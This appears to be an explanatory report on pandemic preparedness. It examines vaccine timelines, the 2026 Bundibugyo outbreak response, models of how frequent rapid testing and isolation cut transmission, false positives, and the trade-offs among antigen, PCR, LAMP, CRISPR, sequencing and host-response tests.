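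In Esvelt's example, Omicron had infected a quarter of Americans, about 83 million people, by day 100 (19 February 2022). That is 26 doublings from a single case, far fewer than the 33 expected without any slowing. Even so, a vaccine that met the 100-day target exactly would have arrived too late to prevent those infections.

The figure of a quarter comes from a CDC survey described in *Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* (Clarke, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The survey tested blood samples for antibodies from infection, so it could count infections that no doctor had diagnosed. The share of Americans with these antibodies rose from about a third in December 2021 to more than half in February 2022. A quarter is probably an underestimate, because people who had already had Covid-19 before catching Omicron would not have added to this rise.

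For Omicron, developers could adapt a vaccine that was already licensed. Even so, UK regulators approved the first updated version on 15 August 2022, 277 days after the sequence. Rewriting the genetic instructions again took only a small part of that time. The work was less urgent than in 2020 because the original vaccines still protected people well against severe illness.

Modellers estimated that a Covid-19 vaccine available after 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths, assuming that countries kept the restrictions they actually imposed. Even this optimistic estimate therefore depends on other measures to slow the virus until a vaccine arrives.

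### How close the mission is

In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates had moved up a trial phase since its previous scorecard. Candidates for Ebola and Rift Valley fever entered phase 2, and one for mpox entered phase 3. Research funding for priority pathogens other than the Covid-19 virus fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. In August 2025, BARDA cancelled 22 mRNA projects.

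A real emergency followed a few months later, when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response by CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. CEPI issued its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials, and the first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case. That interval was more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16.

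No vaccine for Bundibugyo Ebola virus had been approved by day 100, and the first one designed for it entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, day 199. By then DR Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, or 50 for every confirmed case, before anyone knew whether they worked. Developers spent most of the time on trials, as they had with Covid-19.

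Lurie and Kelland conclude that the mission is "within reach". They work for CEPI, which was then seeking another $128 million, so some skepticism seems fair. Their timeline does support the narrower claim that developers can now start a first human trial within weeks.

### Countermeasures that need a test

Some countermeasures, most clearly antivirals, work only if doctors already know who is infected. Antivirals stop a virus from multiplying, so they help most while it is still multiplying. Later, much of the damage comes from the immune system's reaction. Remdesivir had little effect on deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19, but it cut hospital admissions by 87% among high-risk outpatients who started it within seven days of their first symptoms. Patients have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, and doctors prefer to start the flu drug oseltamivir within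 two. A laboratory flu test that takes two days to return a result uses up that entire two-day period.

Ring vaccination needs tests too, because health workers vaccinate the contacts of each confirmed case, and often those contacts' own contacts. This takes fewer doses than vaccinating everyone. In a 2015 trial of the Ebola vaccine Ervebo in Guinea, there were no cases among promptly vaccinated contacts from ten days after they joined. Ebola suits this approach because people typically take a week or more to fall ill and rarely infect others before then. A virus with four days between one infection and the next, as in the imagined city, would go through two more rounds of infection in those ten days, so ring vaccination probably could not keep up even with a perfect test.

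Trials add to the delay because they end only when enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of them on placebo. The researchers needed tests to tell Covid-19 from other illnesses that cause a cough. The final analysis counted 170 confirmed cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

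Mass testing can slow vaccine trials by reducing the number of infections they need to measure whether a vaccine works. If one placebo recipient in 1,000 catches the virus each week, a trial of that size collects 160 placebo cases in about seven and a half weeks. If testing and isolation cut the rate to one in 10,000, collecting them takes about a year and a half. A city that controls its outbreak well would have to rely on trials elsewhere or recruit people at unusually high risk.

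The Bundibugyo trial takes the second route by enrolling contacts of people with confirmed infections (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). It can enroll people only as fast as health workers confirm cases and trace contacts. In August, Lurie and Kelland thought case reporting and contact tracing were far too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

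### Could the gap close?

If vaccines and drugs arrived fast enough, mass testing would add little. Critics of a separate testing layer could point to broad-spectrum drugs that governments stockpile, prototype vaccines for whole virus families, and AI-assisted design.

Stockpiled drugs are the most serious challenge, because they skip nearly every stage. A drug that works against a whole family of viruses could be in use within days of an alarm, and if it prevented infection, nobody would need to know who was infected. Some evidence for influenza is encouraging. In 2025 the American company Cidara reported that one injection of its long-acting drug CD388, at the highest dose, prevented 76% of symptomatic flu cases over 24 weeks. There are few such drugs for most other virus families. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat calls the drug pipeline thin, and the US has closed the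 research centres it had set up to find new antivirals. Stockpiling is easier for a disease that already has a vaccine, such as mpox. Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* describes the global stockpile for that disease.

With prototype vaccines, scientists would take one vaccine per virus family through early trials in advance, then swap in the new sequence when a relative appeared. The 2009 flu pandemic is the closest thing to a test of this idea. When a new H1N1 strain appeared that April, manufacturers already had licensed designs and working factories, and they didn't need to run a large efficacy trial. Americans still got their first doses nearly six months later, shortly before the autumn wave peaked. Part of the delay came from growing the virus in eggs, which mRNA vaccines avoid. The Bundibugyo virus is a less encouraging case. Ervebo, a vaccine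 against a close relative, already existed, but researchers did not begin testing whether it also protects against Bundibugyo until October.

AI has made protein designers much more productive. According to Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, one in a thousand designed binding proteins worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. This could greatly speed up the search for drugs and antibodies, where finding the right molecule can take months or years. But AI would have saved at most two days on the design of Moderna's vaccine. It would help vaccines more if it produced designs that failed less often, or if regulators accepted predictions in place of some trials.

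Even if regulators waived all trials, a vaccine would take two days to design and 14 to produce in a first batch, and the body would need about 14 more to respond. If infections doubled every three days, those 30 days would allow ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth, before the first recipients were protected. Most people would still be waiting for a dose.

Many people in the field think money is the real obstacle. Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral developer READDI, calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem" in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). He may well be right about natural outbreaks. Esvelt also wants governments to stockpile broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines, but he thinks they shouldn't rely on them, because a deliberate attacker may choose an agent that resists known countermeasures.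 He also points out that there is still no vaccine for HIV, so vaccine development may fail even against some natural pathogens.

His answer works better against stockpiles than against vaccines made after the attack, which, like tests, start from the new pathogen's own sequence. But these vaccines still have to go through most of the stages above, so he looks to other defences, such as respirators and cleaner air, to gain time.

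A test has to arrive well before the vaccine to be much use while people wait for one. The 100 Days Mission sets the same 100-day deadline for both. A rapid test that arrived on day 100 could still help during the months of vaccination, but it would come after all 33 doublings.

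## What a test must do to stop transmission

A rapid test that arrives in time helps only if it turns positive before the carrier has caused most of their onward infections. That depends on how the amount of virus in the body changes from day to day.

### The course of one infection

Researchers measure viral load by counting copies of a virus's genetic material in each millilitre of a sample. In *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* (2021), Larremore, Wilder and colleagues pieced together the course of a typical Covid-19 infection from early measurements. For about three days after exposure, there is too little virus for any test to find. The load then passes 1,000 copies per millilitre and climbs steeply, peaking within another three days at between ten million and 100 billion copies. Symptoms, if any, start up to three days after the peak.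 The load falls more slowly than it rose, taking four to nine days from the peak, or from the first symptoms if there are any, to drop below one million copies. Below that level, laboratories find little or no virus that can still infect cells.

PCR turns positive at about 1,000 copies, and rapid antigen tests, which look for viral proteins, at about 100,000. If people are contagious only above one million copies, either test should detect anyone who is contagious when they take it. PCR turns positive only about a day earlier, because the virus multiplies so fast. The one-day figure comes from influenza and from ferrets, since nobody had measured it properly in people with Covid-19. During recovery, PCR's extra sensitivity is mostly a drawback, because it can stay positive for up to three weeks after symptoms start, whereas no study at the time had grown live virus from a patient more than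 nine days after onset.

A single figure for a test's sensitivity is hard to interpret because it depends on when in the infection people were swabbed. Mousa's *Keeping Ahead of Contagion* gives 34 to 80% for antigen tests and 93 to 98% for PCR. If researchers swab many people in their second week of illness, a rapid test will score badly because it misses people who no longer infect anyone. It will also score badly if they swab people a day or two before viral load peaks, and those misses matter a great deal.

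### Treating a patient and stopping spread

Doctors usually test people who are already ill and can stay at home until the result comes. A day's wait need not lead to new infections, but a wrong result could lead to the wrong treatment. In screening, most people feel well and go to work while they wait, so those who are infected can spread the disease before they get a result. Larremore and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should approve faster and cheaper tests for screening, even if they are less sensitive than clinical ones. Harvard Chan School's *Frequent rapid testing could turn national COVID-19 tide within weeks* quotes Larremore describing a Covid-19 test as "a vital tool to break transmission chains and keep the economy open".

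Doctors also need fast results when a drug works only in the first days of illness, as flu antivirals do. Screening requires higher specificity than clinical testing because nearly everyone screened is uninfected.

### A formula for the whole city

Suppose a city asks everyone to test regularly. Let *c* be the share of people who take part, *i* the share of people with positive results who isolate, and *p* the share of a carrier's onward infections that would otherwise happen after the result. Then

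R = R0 × (1 − *c* × *i* × *p*)

Petrie, Hay and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced testing can substantially improve defence*, use the same formula with different letters.

Suppose a virus has an R0 of 3, 80% of people take part in testing, and 80% of those who test positive isolate. Then 64% of infected people isolate. If isolation prevents 70% of each person's onward infections, testing prevents about 45% of all transmission, and R falls to 1.66. With four days between one infection and the next, the outbreak doubles every five and a half days instead of every two and a half. This delays the point at which hospitals fill up but does not prevent it.

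If *c* and *i* rise to 0.95 and *p* rises to 0.8, testing prevents 72% of transmission, R falls to 0.83, and the number of new infections halves about every 15 days.

A better test could not have stopped transmission in the first city. Even if *p* were 1, meaning that every carrier learned of the infection before passing it on, R would be 1.08. Test developers can improve *p* directly, but they influence *c* and *i* only by making tests cheaper and less unpleasant. Sick pay and public trust probably have more effect on both.

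If R0 is 10, *c* × *i* × *p* must exceed 0.9. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 0.97. With *c* and *i* at 0.95, *p* would have to exceed 0.997, which no realistic test could achieve.

The formula assumes, among other things, that everybody mixes evenly and that people who refuse tests are otherwise typical. Suppose the 20% who refuse have twice as many contacts as everybody else. They are twice as likely to catch the virus and, once infected, pass it to twice as many people, so each contributes four times as much to the spread. *Heterogeneity in testing for infectious diseases* multiplies susceptibility by infectiousness in the same way. The refusers then account for half of all transmission, so *c* is in effect 0.5 instead of 0.8, and R in the first example is 2.16. Larremore and colleagues warn that health behaviour clusters socially and geographically.

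Isolation also has to protect the people a carrier lives with. If it doesn't, counting the people who stay home will overestimate *i*. The formula also leaves out how a negative result changes people's behavior. For example, someone might go to a party they would otherwise have skipped. *Testing and Isolation Efficacy* cautions that the direct benefit of faster results may depend on such reactions.

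Other omissions make testing look weaker than it is. Health workers can trace the contacts of each positive case, and masks or immunity may already have lowered R. In that case, the formula should start from the current R instead of R0. If R is 1.5, testing has to prevent only a third of infections.

R is also an average, so it is a poor guide when there are only a few carriers. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* considers a single laboratory worker who catches a potential pandemic pathogen. Without routine tests, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 infections was 42%. Testing five times a week, with a peak sensitivity of 80% and a one-day delay before isolation, reduced this to 12%. That is a large improvement for a small programme, but 12% is still a high risk when the outbreak could become a pandemic.

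### Frequency, speed and sensitivity

*p* depends on how often people test, how long they wait for results and how sensitive the test is. In the imagined city, carriers are contagious for six days. Suppose that they infect people evenly over that time and that the test can first turn positive on the day they become contagious. The table gives *p* for three testing schedules.

| Schedule | Perfect sensitivity, instant result | 80% sensitivity, instant result | Perfect sensitivity, two-day wait |
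|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Every three days | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Weekly | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Missing one carrier in five reduces the effectiveness of daily testing by only four percentage points, because most of the people missed on Monday test positive on Tuesday. Waiting two days for results reduces it by 34 points. Testing weekly instead of daily reduces it even more, partly because some carriers become contagious and recover between tests.

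Larremore and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more realistic model of infection. They simulated 10,000 people with varying viral loads and compared a PCR-like test that detects 1,000 copies with a rapid one that detects 100,000. Testing weekly removed 62 to 66% of total infectiousness, and testing fortnightly removed 45 to 47%. The choice of test made little difference. These totals include the effect of the 35% of people who isolated because they felt ill, so testing accounts for only part of the reduction.

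Waiting for a test result reduces how much transmission isolation can prevent. In one example, an infected person takes a test on day 6, two days after the peak, when 35% of their infectiousness has already passed. Isolation after an instant result prevents the other 65%. If the result takes two days, another 34% passes during the wait, and isolation prevents only 31%.

The team then simulated these infections in two populations. One resembled a large university, with 20,000 people who all mixed with one another and about one infection arriving from outside each day. The other copied the households and age groups of New York City. In both, the frequency of testing mattered far more than the choice of test. With an R0 of 2.5, testing every two weeks left the university's outbreak uncontrolled, while weekly testing greatly reduced its surges.

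The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation in which screening starts when 4% of people are infected. When 75% of people took a rapid test every three days, the epidemic headed for extinction within six weeks and total infections fell by 88%, even with 10% of samples spoiled. Mousa's article describes the 88% as a cut in transmission, which overstates the effect of testing. Everyone who tested positive isolated, and R started at 1.5 because other measures were already in place. Preventing somewhat more than a third of transmission was therefore enough to turn growth into decline, which over time reduced total infections by 88%.

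Sensitivity matters more when tests are less frequent. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* modelled a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day term, with ten students infected at the start, ten more infections arriving from outside each week and an R of 2.5. With a test of 70% sensitivity, daily screening would lead to 162 infections, screening every three days to 379 and weekly screening to 1,840. Relying on symptoms alone would lead to 4,970. Raising the sensitivity to 90% cut infections by 8% under daily screening, to 149, but by 39% under weekly screening, to 1,118.

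Price usually determines how often people are tested. *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* assumed $50 for a PCR test, $10 for a saliva test and $5 for an antigen test. A budget that covers a $5 test for everybody every day would cover a $50 test for everybody only every ten days. In the imagined city, testing every ten days gives a *p* of 0.3 even with perfect sensitivity and instant results, compared with 0.88 for the daily test that misses one carrier in five.

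### The case for more sensitive tests

Critics of rapid tests rightly point out that in the first days of infection, a carrier may have enough virus to infect people but too little for an antigen test to detect. Larremore and colleagues largely rule this out by assuming that nobody is contagious below one million copies. Petrie and colleagues assume that contagiousness rises gradually, and that rapid tests miss at least 10% of carriers even at high viral loads because people make mistakes with swabs. In their model, daily PCR prevents more transmission than daily antigen testing unless the laboratory takes more than about a day to return results for a virus that peaks on day 3, or two days for one that peaks on day 6.

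Petrie and colleagues also considered a virus that is contagious at loads 100 times lower. Frequent PCR did only slightly worse, but antigen testing alone could not control any of their example pathogens. How much virus it takes to infect someone is therefore central to the dispute, and they acknowledge that data on it are very limited.

Testing again the next day can catch an infection that the first test missed, if misses are random. Repeat testing helps less if the same person keeps swabbing badly, or has little virus in the nose while shedding a lot from the throat. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues urge caution about their own estimate that antigen tests twice a day could prevent almost 80% of transmission.

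Omicron strengthened the critics' case. *Multiscale Infectious Disease Dynamics* (Middleton, 2025) revisits the 2021 claim in work done jointly with Larremore. It compares the original virus in people without immunity and Omicron in people with some immunity from vaccination or earlier infection. Omicron's peak viral loads were lower, and rapid tests needed about one million copies to detect it instead of 100,000. The typical period in which a rapid test could detect the infection shrank from 6.6 days to 2.2. The delay between PCR turning positive and a rapid test turning positive grew from 1.4 days to 2.8.

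A head start of 2.8 days more than offsets a two-day wait for a laboratory result. Rapid tests prevented more transmission of the original virus than PCR with a two-day turnaround, but PCR prevented more transmission of Omicron, whether people tested twice a week, weekly or when symptoms began. In the imagined city, if a laboratory test turns positive two days before the carrier becomes contagious, the result arrives by the time the carrier can infect anyone, so the last column of the table becomes identical to the first.

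With Omicron, symptoms also started three to five days earlier relative to peak viral load, so many people tested on the first day of a cough, got a negative result and went out. Someone with only one or two rapid tests did best to wait until two days after symptoms began to use them.

Middleton's comparison may understate the case for rapid tests. It assumes that people would take both tests equally often and participate at the same rate, but they may be readier to use a cheap test at home than to visit a clinic. A two-day turnaround is also hard to guarantee. English laboratories developed backlogs in late April 2020, when the government began testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential facilities. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* modelled the effect of turnaround times using data from a Cambridge laboratory, and found that a laboratory kept slightly below capacity prevented more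 transmission than an overloaded one. According to Petrie and colleagues, before vaccines arrived, no country outside China could consistently test more than 0.1% of its population per day, a rate that would test each resident once every 1,000 days.

People would probably lack immunity to a new pandemic virus, as they did to the original Covid-19 virus, so the curve from 2020 may be a better guide than Omicron's, though nobody can know that in advance.

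The 2021 claim therefore seems right about frequency and speed but seems to understate the importance of sensitivity. Planners would do best with a test that is both fast and sensitive. Petrie and colleagues estimate that daily PCR with results in eight hours would prevent 98% of a fully compliant carrier's onward infections with the original Covid-19 virus. Bringing an R0 of 2.5 below 1 would then require a *c* × *i* of only about 0.61. If the results took 72 hours, the same compliance would lower R only to 2.3.

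Even the eight-hour test would not bring R below 1 if too few people cooperated. With 70% taking part and 80% of those who test positive isolating, R would be about 1.13. *Comparison of molecular testing strategies for COVID-19 control*, a modelling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, likewise concluded that testing alone was unlikely to bring R below 1 at the levels of immunity then current. Testing can still be worthwhile without achieving that. Petrie and colleagues find that fast PCR every three days, with half the population taking part and 95% effective isolation, would prevent 38% of transmission, which matches an estimate of the effect of closing schools and universities.

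### False positives and second tests

One day of mass testing in the imagined city (80% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity) produced 800 true positives and 4,995 false ones. The city could cope with that once. But if everyone tests daily and errors are random, an uninfected person has a 39% chance of at least one false positive within 100 days. If each false positive keeps someone home for five days, about 25,000 uninfected people, or 2.5% of the city, are stuck at home at any time.

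Retesting everyone who tests positive removes most of the false positives. If the second test has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 640 of the 800 infected people test positive again, but only about 25 of the 4,995 uninfected people do. Someone who tests positive twice is therefore infected 96% of the time, compared with 14% for someone who tests positive once.

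However, the second test wrongly clears 160 carriers. The first test missed another 200, so 360 of the 1,000 infected people are now free to go out. A second test with 99% sensitivity would confirm 792 of the 800 carriers the first test detected. Another option is to ask people whose two results disagree to stay at home until a third test the next day.

The assumption that the two tests' errors are independent is weak. Some people may carry a harmless microbe that sets off the same reaction every time, a batch of tests may be faulty, or somebody may misread the faint line twice. If a fifth of the false positives have such a lasting cause, about 1,000 uninfected people will test positive again, along with 20 others by chance, and a double positive will be right only 39% of the time. Using a different kind of test the second time, ideally one that detects a different part of the virus, makes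 shared errors less likely.

False negatives can also repeat. A carrier whose viral load is too low to detect at nine o'clock will probably test negative again at ten. Waiting a day to retest gives the virus time to multiply but keeps a healthy person at home longer.

A second test can also show whether an infection is growing or clearing. *Viral dynamics of acute SARS-CoV-2 infection* found that when a second PCR test within two days showed more virus than the first, the infection was much more likely to be growing than clearing. PCR also detects many people who are recovering and no longer contagious. They are true positives, but isolating them prevents no transmission. In Middleton's model of Omicron, letting people leave isolation after a negative rapid test cut their average time in isolation from five days to just over three, with little extra transmission.

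False positives are worst when infections are rare. If 5% of the city were infected, the same test would give 40,000 true positives and 4,750 false ones, and a health department could reasonably skip the second test. Early in an outbreak, small differences in specificity determine whether people keep trusting the programme. *Rapid Antigen Test LumiraDx vs. Real Time Polymerase Chain Reaction* reports that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control asked for a specificity of at least 98%. At 98%, with one resident in 1,000 infected, the city would get nearly 20,000 false positives in a day, and only one positive in 26 would be correct. Petrie and colleagues think the number of people wrongly isolated would be manageable, which is plausible for a test with specificity well above that minimum.

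### Which pathogens testing can control

Symptoms can reveal an infection without a test. For some diseases they do this well enough that mass testing of people without symptoms would add little.

*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) shows when isolating people at the onset of symptoms is enough to control an outbreak. The result depends on θ (theta), the share of onward infection that happens before symptoms or without them. If everyone who develops symptoms isolates as soon as they begin, R falls to R0 × θ, so the outbreak shrinks when θ is below 1/R0. This is the earlier testing formula with *c* and *i* equal to 1 and *p* equal to 1 − θ.

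The table applies the rule to five infections. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* gives the θ value for Covid-19, which has an uncertainty range of 50 to 92%. The other θ values come from Fraser and colleagues. The R0 values for influenza and Covid-19 come from Petrie and colleagues.

| Infection | R0 | θ | R if all carriers isolate at the first symptom |
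|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 2 to 4 | Below 11% | Below 0.5 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 |
| Influenza, 1918 type | 2.5 | 30 to 50% | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Covid-19, original virus | 2.5 | 62% | 1.55 |
| HIV | Up to 5 | Above 80% | Up to 4 or more |

SARS and the original Covid-19 virus are close relatives with similar R0 values, yet health workers stopped SARS by finding and isolating patients. People with SARS became most contagious several days after falling ill. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* gives this timing as a possible reason SARS was much easier to control.

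In theory, testing could contain influenza. With an R0 of 2.5, more than 60% of transmission has to be prevented across a city. Petrie and colleagues estimate a *p* of 0.96 for daily PCR with an eight-hour turnaround, so 80% participation and 80% isolation would bring R just below 1. But there is hardly any room for delay. Among people who comply fully, getting results after 20 hours instead of ten leaves 3.2 times as much transmission for a virus that peaks on day 3, and 1.6 times as much for one that peaks on day 9.

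Middleton's simulations of influenza A show that testing can detect many infections without preventing much transmission. In one simulation, three quarters of infected people took a PCR test two to seven days after exposure and waited two days for the result. The tests detected half of all infections but cut transmission by only 2%, because most results came too late. Two rapid tests on consecutive days, starting when symptoms began, detected 60% of infections and cut transmission by 38%. The same PCR schedule cut transmission of Covid-19 by 28%, so a testing plan that works for one virus may not work as well for another.

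**Measles** spreads too easily for testing alone to stop it in a population without immunity. Estimates of its R0 vary, but if it is 15, testing would have to prevent more than 93% of transmission. If 95% of people took part and 95% of positives isolated, even a perfect test would leave R at about 1.5. Petrie and colleagues found that daily PCR with this level of cooperation could control every pathogen they considered except measles. Most people are immune to measles, however, which lowers the starting R. If 80% of a city were immune, R would start at 3, and testing could plausibly bring it below 1. If a new virus were as contagious as measles and no one was immune, testing could only slow it.

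Mousa gives **Ebola** an average R0 of 1.95 and notes that patients become most contagious after symptoms start. A health service can therefore control the disease by isolating patients promptly, without screening healthy people. But patients are hard to recognise, because early Ebola looks like malaria or typhoid. In the West African epidemic that began in 2013, the virus went unrecognised for months, and more than 11,000 people died. A village clinic with a quick, accurate test could isolate a feverish patient the same day instead of waiting for a distant laboratory. False positives are more dangerous here than in an office, because a malaria patient sent to an Ebola ward might catch Ebola there.

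When carriers of a pathogen have no symptoms, only tests can identify them. Fraser and colleagues calculate that isolating people with AIDS and tracing their contacts would have done little to stop the early spread of HIV, because so much transmission happened before infected people fell ill.

If the silent period is long, the test can be slow. If carriers feel well and infect others at a steady rate for five years, those tested annually learn of their infection after six months on average, so *p* is 0.9, and waiting two weeks for the result hardly changes it. An R0 of 5 could then fall below 1 if *c* × *i* were above 0.89. But isolation would be difficult. People with HIV can live ordinary lives and avoid infecting others by using condoms and drugs, whereas carriers of an airborne equivalent could not stay at home for four and a half years. They would need a drug that stopped them from being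 contagious, or respirators they could tolerate every day, before their test results did much good.

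## Kinds of rapid test and the time needed to make a new one

A village clinic can isolate an Ebola patient the same day only if its test detects the virus causing the illness. If that virus is new or rare, someone may have to develop the test first. How long this takes depends mostly on whether the test detects the pathogen's proteins, its genetic material or the body's reaction to it.

### How each kind works

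The home test that most people used for Covid-19 is an antigen strip. The user stirs a swab in liquid and drips the liquid onto one end of the strip. As the liquid flows towards the other end, it picks up antibodies attached to tiny coloured particles. These antibodies bind to the viral protein if the sample contains it. Further along, a row of fixed antibodies binds to a different part of the protein and holds the coloured particles in place, so a line appears. The strip doesn't multiply the protein, so it needs about 100 times as much virus as PCR does.

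To make a strip, a developer needs two antibodies that bind to different parts of the same protein and to nothing else in the nose. IFP says producing these antibodies takes weeks to months and often begins with immunising rabbits or other animals.

PCR can detect a small amount of virus because it copies a chosen stretch of the virus's genome many times. If the genome is RNA, an enzyme first converts it into DNA. The machine heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that primers can bind to either end of the chosen stretch and an enzyme can build a new strand from each. Every cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into about a billion, which is enough to detect with a fluorescent dye. A sample with a thousandth as much virus needs about ten more cycles.

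In a laboratory, the whole process takes two to three hours, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) in *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* (2026). Cartridge machines, such as Cepheid's GeneXpert, carry out every step inside a sealed container in about an hour. A nurse with limited laboratory training can run one, but it needs electricity and is usually in a district hospital. IPPS therefore calls them "near-point-of-care".

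Loop-mediated isothermal amplification (LAMP) also copies genetic material, but at a constant temperature of about 65°C. Its enzyme pushes the two strands apart as it copies, so the sample doesn't need repeated heating and cooling. Four to six primers bind to different parts of the target, and the new strands fold into loops from which copying can start again. A small battery-powered heater is enough, and a sensor or a colour change shows the result in about half an hour. Sets of six primers are harder to design than pairs, and the primers sometimes stick to one another and start copying when there is no virus in the sample.

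CRISPR-based tests use an enzyme that carries a short guide molecule matching part of the pathogen's genome. When the guide binds to its match, the enzyme cuts up loose genetic material nearby, including reporter molecules that glow when cut. Most versions need LAMP or a similar step first to approach PCR's sensitivity, so they are seldom faster than LAMP alone. Their main attraction is that one device can carry many guides. IFP says such arrays can check for hundreds or even thousands of pathogens at once, but neither the arrays nor home molecular tests were widely used in 2024.

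Portable metagenomic sequencing works without a pre-selected target. In the best-known portable device, the MinION from Oxford Nanopore, strands of DNA or RNA pass through tiny holes in a membrane and disturb an electric current, and software infers the genetic sequence from the disturbances. The device fits in a pocket, but preparing a sample still requires a laboratory bench. Staff have to extract the genetic material, remove as much human DNA as they can, and attach adapters that feed the strands into the holes.

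Detecting a pathogen takes less sequencing in a sample from one person than in a city's sewage. Kaufman's figures for pooled swabs imply that about one in 50 genetic fragments from an average infected person's nose comes from the Covid-19 virus. Someone in the first day or two of infection may have thousands of times less virus, so sequencing can still miss the people it is most important for a screening programme to find.

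Host-response tests measure the body's reaction instead of the pathogen. When cells detect a virus, they switch on certain genes and release certain proteins, many of which are the same whichever virus is responsible. TriVerity, which American regulators cleared in January 2025, measures the activity of 29 human genes in a blood sample. In about 30 minutes, it estimates an emergency patient's likelihood of having a bacterial infection, having a viral infection, and becoming severely ill, but it cannot identify the virus.

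### Fast tests need a known target

The table compares the kinds of rapid test. The prices are rough figures for 2025–26 and vary a lot with the buyer and order size. The last column gives design time only and excludes trials, approval and manufacture.

| Kind of test | Time to result | Price per test | Sensitivity | Equipment | Time to redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigen strip | 15–30 minutes | $1–10 | Lowest | None | Weeks to months |
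| Laboratory PCR | 2–3 hours, plus transport | About $50 in the US | Highest | Laboratory and trained staff | Days |
| Cartridge PCR | About an hour | About $20 in poorer countries | Close to laboratory PCR | Machine and electricity | Days |
| LAMP | About 30 minutes | $25–50 for home use | Usually between strips and PCR | Small heater, often built in | Days |
| CRISPR-based | 30–90 minutes | No settled market price | Close to PCR after a copying step | Heater, sometimes a reader | Days |
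| Portable metagenomic sequencing | 6–24 hours | Hundreds of dollars or more | Poor when virus is scarce | Sequencer, computer and laboratory bench | None |
| Host response | 10–30 minutes | Tens of dollars or more | Depends on the body's reaction | From none to a benchtop machine | None |

Tests that can identify an unknown pathogen are too slow or too expensive for daily use, so daily testing needs a known target. Testing everyone once in the imagined city of one million would cost about $5 million with $5 strips. Sequencing at $1,500 a sample, the figure in Threat Net's plans, would cost $1.5 billion, and most results would arrive the next day at best.

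No device appears to have overcome this trade-off by late 2026. IFP cites a roadmap for a cheap, rapid metagenomic device, but thought in 2024 that such a device was at least several years away. Some hospitals can now sequence a patient's sample within a working day, which is fast enough to help a doctor treat severe pneumonia but too slow to screen children as they arrive at school.

Test developers can reduce the trade-off by covering more targets. A panel checks for a list of pathogens that cause similar symptoms, and a family-wide test targets a stretch of genome that related viruses share. Both can detect only pathogens within a range chosen in advance. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes an example. At the end of March 2026, the outbreak-monitoring service BEACON picked up a cluster of 35 unexplained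 illnesses in Burundi, five of them fatal. Laboratories tested for more than 200 pathogens, including the major filoviruses (the family that includes Ebola virus), and found none of them. The next step was metagenomic sequencing.

Host-response tests come closest to being both fast and pathogen-agnostic, but they give much less information. Suppose that on day 40 of the imagined outbreak, when 1,000 residents have the new virus, another 5% of the city has a cold or flu. A test that detects 80% of all viral infections and never reacts to anything else would detect 800 people with the new virus and about 40,000 with a cold or flu, so only one positive result in 51 would come from someone with the new virus.

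That might still be worthwhile for a week or two, because the city would ask 4% of residents to stay at home instead of all of them, and it could begin screening before anyone had designed a specific test. But the tests that regulators have cleared are for people already ill. Screening would need a test that works in people who feel well, preferably on a nasal swab, and there is much less evidence for such a test. Screening would also fail against a pathogen that provokes little early reaction, which may be how a silent pathogen behaves.

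### Ten days, 45 days, 90 days

IFP accepts the need for a known target and aims to shorten the time it takes to make the test. Its Triple Rapid Framework sets a goal of producing 10,000 tests within ten days of detecting an outbreak, each simple enough to use at home and able to give a result within a minute. The name refers to rapid reconfiguration, deployment and results.

IFP favours tests for one pathogen, or a few, over pathogen-agnostic ones because sequencing is still too expensive and complicated for routine use. It also argues that an emerging outbreak usually narrows the search to a single pathogen anyway. This reasoning is persuasive once a health department has the pathogen's sequence, but less so in the weeks before anyone knows what is spreading.

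A stock of 10,000 tests suits an outbreak that is detected very early. If it is detected when ten people are infected, and infections double every four days, there will be about 57 infections when the tests arrive ten days later. That leaves about 175 tests per infection, enough for health workers to test households, colleagues and hospital staff repeatedly. In the imagined city, where the outbreak is detected at 1,000 infections, there are almost 5,700 by the time the tests arrive, and fewer than two tests for each. The stock is also small for screening, which depends on frequent testing, because 10,000 tests would cover only 1,000 people tested daily for ten days.

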